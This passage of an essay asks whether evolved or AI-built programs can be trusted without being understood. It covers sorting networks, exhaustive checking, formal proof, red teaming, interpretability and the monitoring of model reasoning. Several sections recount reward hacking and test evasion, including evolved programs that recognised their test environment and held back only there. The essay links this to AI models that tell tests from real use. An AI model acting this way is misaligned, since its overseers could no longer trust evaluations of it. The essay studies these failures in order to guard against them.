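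Hillis could not give this kind of explanation for his own programs. The explanation also applies to a second network, found by Van Voorhis, which has 61 comparators and only nine layers. Van Voorhis's network follows the same plan but uses 17 comparators for the eight middle numbers.

So an extremely short network can still have an explanation, but finding it may depend on how the network is written down. With the wires numbered from 1 to 16, the fifth layer of Van Voorhis's network is (2,3), (5,9), (4,13), (6,11), (7,10), (8,12), (14,15), which looks arbitrary. Wang writes the same layer in binary, which shows that every comparator joins two wires whose labels have the same number of 1s. *A 16-Key Sorting Network*, a book chapter that Sergeev doesn't mention, makes the network's structure easier to see by swapping the labels of just two pairs of wires.

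The test doesn't show whether evolved networks can be explained. Green designed his network, so there was probably a plan to find, whereas evolution has no plan and may use one comparator for several unrelated purposes. But if Hillis's 61-comparator network kept its opening, only 29 comparators remain to be explained, and they have to sort only 151 patterns. A natural first step would be to check whether they follow a plan like Green's. The 60-comparator networks that computers have found, which use less of the cube, would be a harder test.

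### Programs that people explained later

Other evolved programs baffled people at first but turned out to be at least partly explicable. Kelly describes Tierra, a simulated world built by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computer time. *Evolving Parallel Computation* explains that shorter programs copy themselves faster, which strongly favors small size. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, the shortest he could write, and hoped evolution might shorten it to about 75. The next morning he found one with 22 that copied itself without borrowing code from other programs.

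Ray told Kelly that he was "completely baffled". But he worked out the basic algorithm well enough to post it online. A student at MIT who saw the post tried to rebuild the program from the description, without seeing the code, and could not get below 31 instructions. Ray's explanation was evidently enough for someone else to write a working program, but it did not explain how the evolved program used nine fewer instructions.

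John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, evolved a formula to tell which of two intertwined spirals each of about 200 points lay on. *Out of Control* calls the formula, a long series of nested sines and conditions, incomprehensible even to a mathematician. Koza eventually worked out how it functioned by going back through its ancestors. Nothing in the experiment favored simple solutions, so the formula was full of redundant parts that made it hard to read. Hillis's networks would have been hard to understand for nearly the opposite reason, because they had little room for redundancy. Koza's method might still have helped, since earlier generations can show what a comparator replaced and which failures it fixed.

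In 2023, Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, an AI system that learned by trial and error to write short sorting routines in a processor's basic instructions. One of its improvements is simple to explain. An existing routine for sorting three numbers *A*, *B* and *C* found the smallest of all three, even though an earlier step had already ensured that *B* was no larger than *C*. AlphaDev's version compares only *A* and *B*, which saves an instruction. People had overlooked this shortcut but understood it as soon as they examined the code.

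## Trusting a program without understanding it

Hillis thought people could rely on a program without being able to explain it. In his 1995 account he asked how he knew that his evolved sorting program would work, and answered, "I test it." He argued that passengers who would be frightened to fly with an evolved program nobody understands already accept something similar, because a human pilot is "a program that was produced by a very similar method". He had much less confidence in the plane, which many very smart engineers had designed very precisely. He remembered flying on a 747 with Minsky, who found a card describing the plane's hundreds of thousands of tiny parts and asked Hillis whether that made him feel confident.

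### The pilot and the program

The argument shows that being unable to explain something is not enough reason to refuse to trust it. Nobody can fully explain how a pilot's brain lands a plane, but passengers trust pilots anyway. Hillis told Ferriss something similar in 2024, when he compared computers to brewing. Brewers knew which steps made good beer and which made bad beer without knowing why.

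But passengers have other reasons to trust pilots, and most of them don't apply to an evolved program. A pilot is on board and wants to live. A pilot also knows without being told that the passengers should arrive uninjured, whereas an evolved program has only the abilities that its score rewarded. Pilots are enough alike that a century of flying has shown how they fail, for example when tired or distracted, so airlines can schedule rest and put a second pilot in the cockpit. Investigators can also ask a pilot why the plane turned back. The answer may be partly a story, as Hillis would say, but they can compare it with the flight data.

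A program could build up its own record faster than a pilot could, since a thousand planes can fly with the same program, though they would all share any fault in it. The record would also have to be very long. If a program completes *n* flights without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in ten million flights would take about 30 million flights without a failure, and the count would start again with every important change to the program.

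Hillis also trusted his sorting program because it descended from hundreds of thousands of programs that had done the job, and whose "lives depended on doing the job". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because those ancestors survived by scoring well, and a program can score well for reasons other than doing the job.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how Robert Feldt ran into this problem in 1997. He was trying to evolve software that would stop a plane on an aircraft carrier by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which counted as a very gentle stop. These programs would have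 wrecked a real plane, even though their pedigree was excellent by Hillis's standard.

### Checking every case

Someone can trust a sixteen-input sorting network without knowing how it was made, because 65,536 tests settle whether it works. With 64 inputs, the same method takes 2^64 tests, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At the speed of the program that checked a 31-input network in 8 to 15 seconds, they would take 2,200 to 4,100 years. A million computers could finish in a day or two, but each additional input doubles the number of tests.

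The check is far easier if we know how the network is built. Batcher's network for 64 inputs sorts each half with the same 32-input network, then merges the halves. Checking the smaller network takes 2^32 tests, or 16 to 30 seconds at the same speed. Once sorted, each half is a row of 0s followed by a row of 1s. There are 33 such patterns, one for each possible number of 0s, so the merge has to handle only 33 × 33 = 1,089 cases, and the whole check takes less than a minute.

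We can even skip the 1,089 cases, because a short argument covers merges of every size that Batcher's method uses. The merge first sorts the values on the odd-numbered wires and, separately, those on the even-numbered wires. In a sorted half, the odd wires hold either as many 0s as the even wires or one more, so over both halves they hold at most two more. If the difference is zero or one, the whole list is now in order. If it is two, exactly one neighbouring pair is wrong, with a 1 on an even wire and a 0 on the next odd wire. Comparing every even wire with the wire after it corrects this. In the four-wire network from the first section, (1,3) and (2,4) sort the odd and even wires, and (2,3) makes the correction.

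Hillis could do without an explanation for a network with 16 inputs. But an evolved network may not have parts that can be checked separately, so at 64 inputs the lack of an explanation could make a complete check impractical.

A complete check also needs a complete definition of success. For sorting, the output must be in order and must contain the same numbers as the input. Sorting networks always meet the second condition, since comparators only move numbers around, but other programs may not. Lehman and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs programs by simulated evolution. They scored each repair by whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as in order. Running that program on every possible input would not have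 exposed the fault, because the definition of success left out the second condition.

Neither requirement can be met for an AI system that answers questions or flies a plane. Twenty words chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 sequences, and nobody can write down in advance what a good response to each would be.

### Proof before understanding

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, so it extends complete checking to problems that no amount of testing could settle. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Roughly, it implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language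 in which a computer can check every step. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge released no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they give four conditions that it had to meet:

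1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and it was already part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

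The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run as a program, in case the source contained malicious code. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors.

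This required people to understand the statement and the method of checking, but not to trust Claude or understand the proof. The same was true when people checked Hillis's networks using the zero-one principle.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed it the next day, after six checkers had accepted it in a five-hour run. As with sorting networks, the shortest version was not the easiest to understand, and Sernau also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines.

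Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers and two other estimates. But the guide leaves the upper bound unproved, reducing it to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

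Many mathematicians think this later work is the important part. Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems had been useful because solving one was a certain sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and eventually teach to students. If AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks, the solutions may arrive without anyone doing that work.

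In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs together, as they already do with some human proofs.

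The medallists' objection concerns what else people can do with the Riemann proof, not its certainty. An unexplained network with 61 comparators sorts sixteen numbers correctly, but we learn little from it about how to sort seventeen, whereas anyone who understands Batcher's method can use it at any size.

A more serious limit of proof as a way of trusting AI systems is that it applies only to what people can state formally. For example, someone could try to prove that a landing program never exceeds a certain force in a simulator. If the simulator recorded enormous forces as zero, as Feldt's did, the program could still be dangerous even with a valid proof.

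### Searching for failures

A tester who can't check every case can look for cases that fail. Random testing is a slow way to find them. The sixteen-wire network with ten failures, for example, would need about 19,600 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Hillis's parasites could search more efficiently.

AI developers use a related method called red teaming, in which people or other AI models try to provoke a system into doing something it shouldn't. The developers can then train the system on the failures. This resembles co-evolution, but Hillis could finish by running his best network on every sequence, and AI developers have no such final check.

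If a search finds no failures in a system, the search may only have been too weak. The 179-comparator network mentioned in the first section sorted all but one of 28,024 patterns. Testing a random half of those patterns would have had an even chance of missing the fault. Parasites might have missed it too, since nothing would have guided them toward the one failing pattern before one of them happened to hit it.

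Tests become even less reliable if the system can behave differently during a test. Lehman and colleagues give an example from Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again.

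The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. That helped, but some programs now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

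These programs had no intentions, and selection kept the ones that passed. Training could have a similar effect on an AI model if it rewarded good behavior in tests and the model could distinguish tests from ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal that the model behaved differently in ordinary use. Ofria's solution worked because it measured what the programs did outside the test.

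### Looking inside

Another way to catch such behavior is to examine how a system produces its answers. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The edible objects changed every generation, so the networks had to learn to identify them from rewards and punishments. Some scored very well, but when the researchers looked at their structure, they found that these networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they could sense.

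Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could get a high score by reversing its response each time, without identifying anything. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order. The problem had not shown in the scores, but a network with so few connections could hardly have been doing what the researchers intended.

Current language models are much harder to inspect than sorting networks, because they contain billions of adjustable numbers. Interpretability researchers can remove or alter part of a model and see how its answers change, much as one can delete a comparator from a sorting network. They have linked some patterns of internal activity to recognisable concepts and traced parts of some computations. But nobody has a complete account of how a large language model works.

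A partial explanation can be useful if it exposes a shortcut like the alternating responses. It is less useful for showing that a model has no shortcuts, since one could lie in a part nobody has explained. Interpretability therefore has the same weakness as a search for failures, unless the explanation is complete.

An easier way to see some of what a model is doing is to read its reasoning, which many models write out before they act. Developers often have a second AI model read this text and review the first one's actions. But this monitoring may be getting less dependable. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

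### Hillis on the risks of AI

Hillis did not treat his argument about pilots as a reason to be calm about AI. In 1995 he compared people to amoebas that can't figure out what they are creating. He expected the next few decades to bring changes that people could not understand, and said, "I find that both frightening and exciting."

He was more specific in 2024, when Kevin Kelly asked him on Ferriss's podcast to rank his worries. He began with AI and said he didn't deny that it was an existential risk "for humans as we know them". He thought that what is good about humans could continue in AIs. But he thought AI was more likely to help people deal with climate change and the next epidemic, and avoid nuclear war.

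Hillis called himself a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist, partly because people find it easier to imagine problems than solutions. When he told his friends that they would one day carry a phone in their pocket, they all said they would never want it, and gave sensible reasons. He also pointed to smallpox and childhood hunger as examples of how much the world had improved in his lifetime.

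That history is some reason for hope, but it is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. People can look back only on disasters that somebody survived, so they would see a long record of recoveries whether the risk was small or large. Hillis allowed for a future in which life on Earth recovers from a catastrophe without humans.

Hillis has also suggested a way to make AI more trustworthy. Kundu (2025), in *TL;DR Shorts*, summarises a video in which he says that AI still lacks critical thinking and needs a source of truth. He is interested in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, that would record where each piece of information came from. This would help people check an AI system's answers against their sources, though it would not explain how the system reached them.
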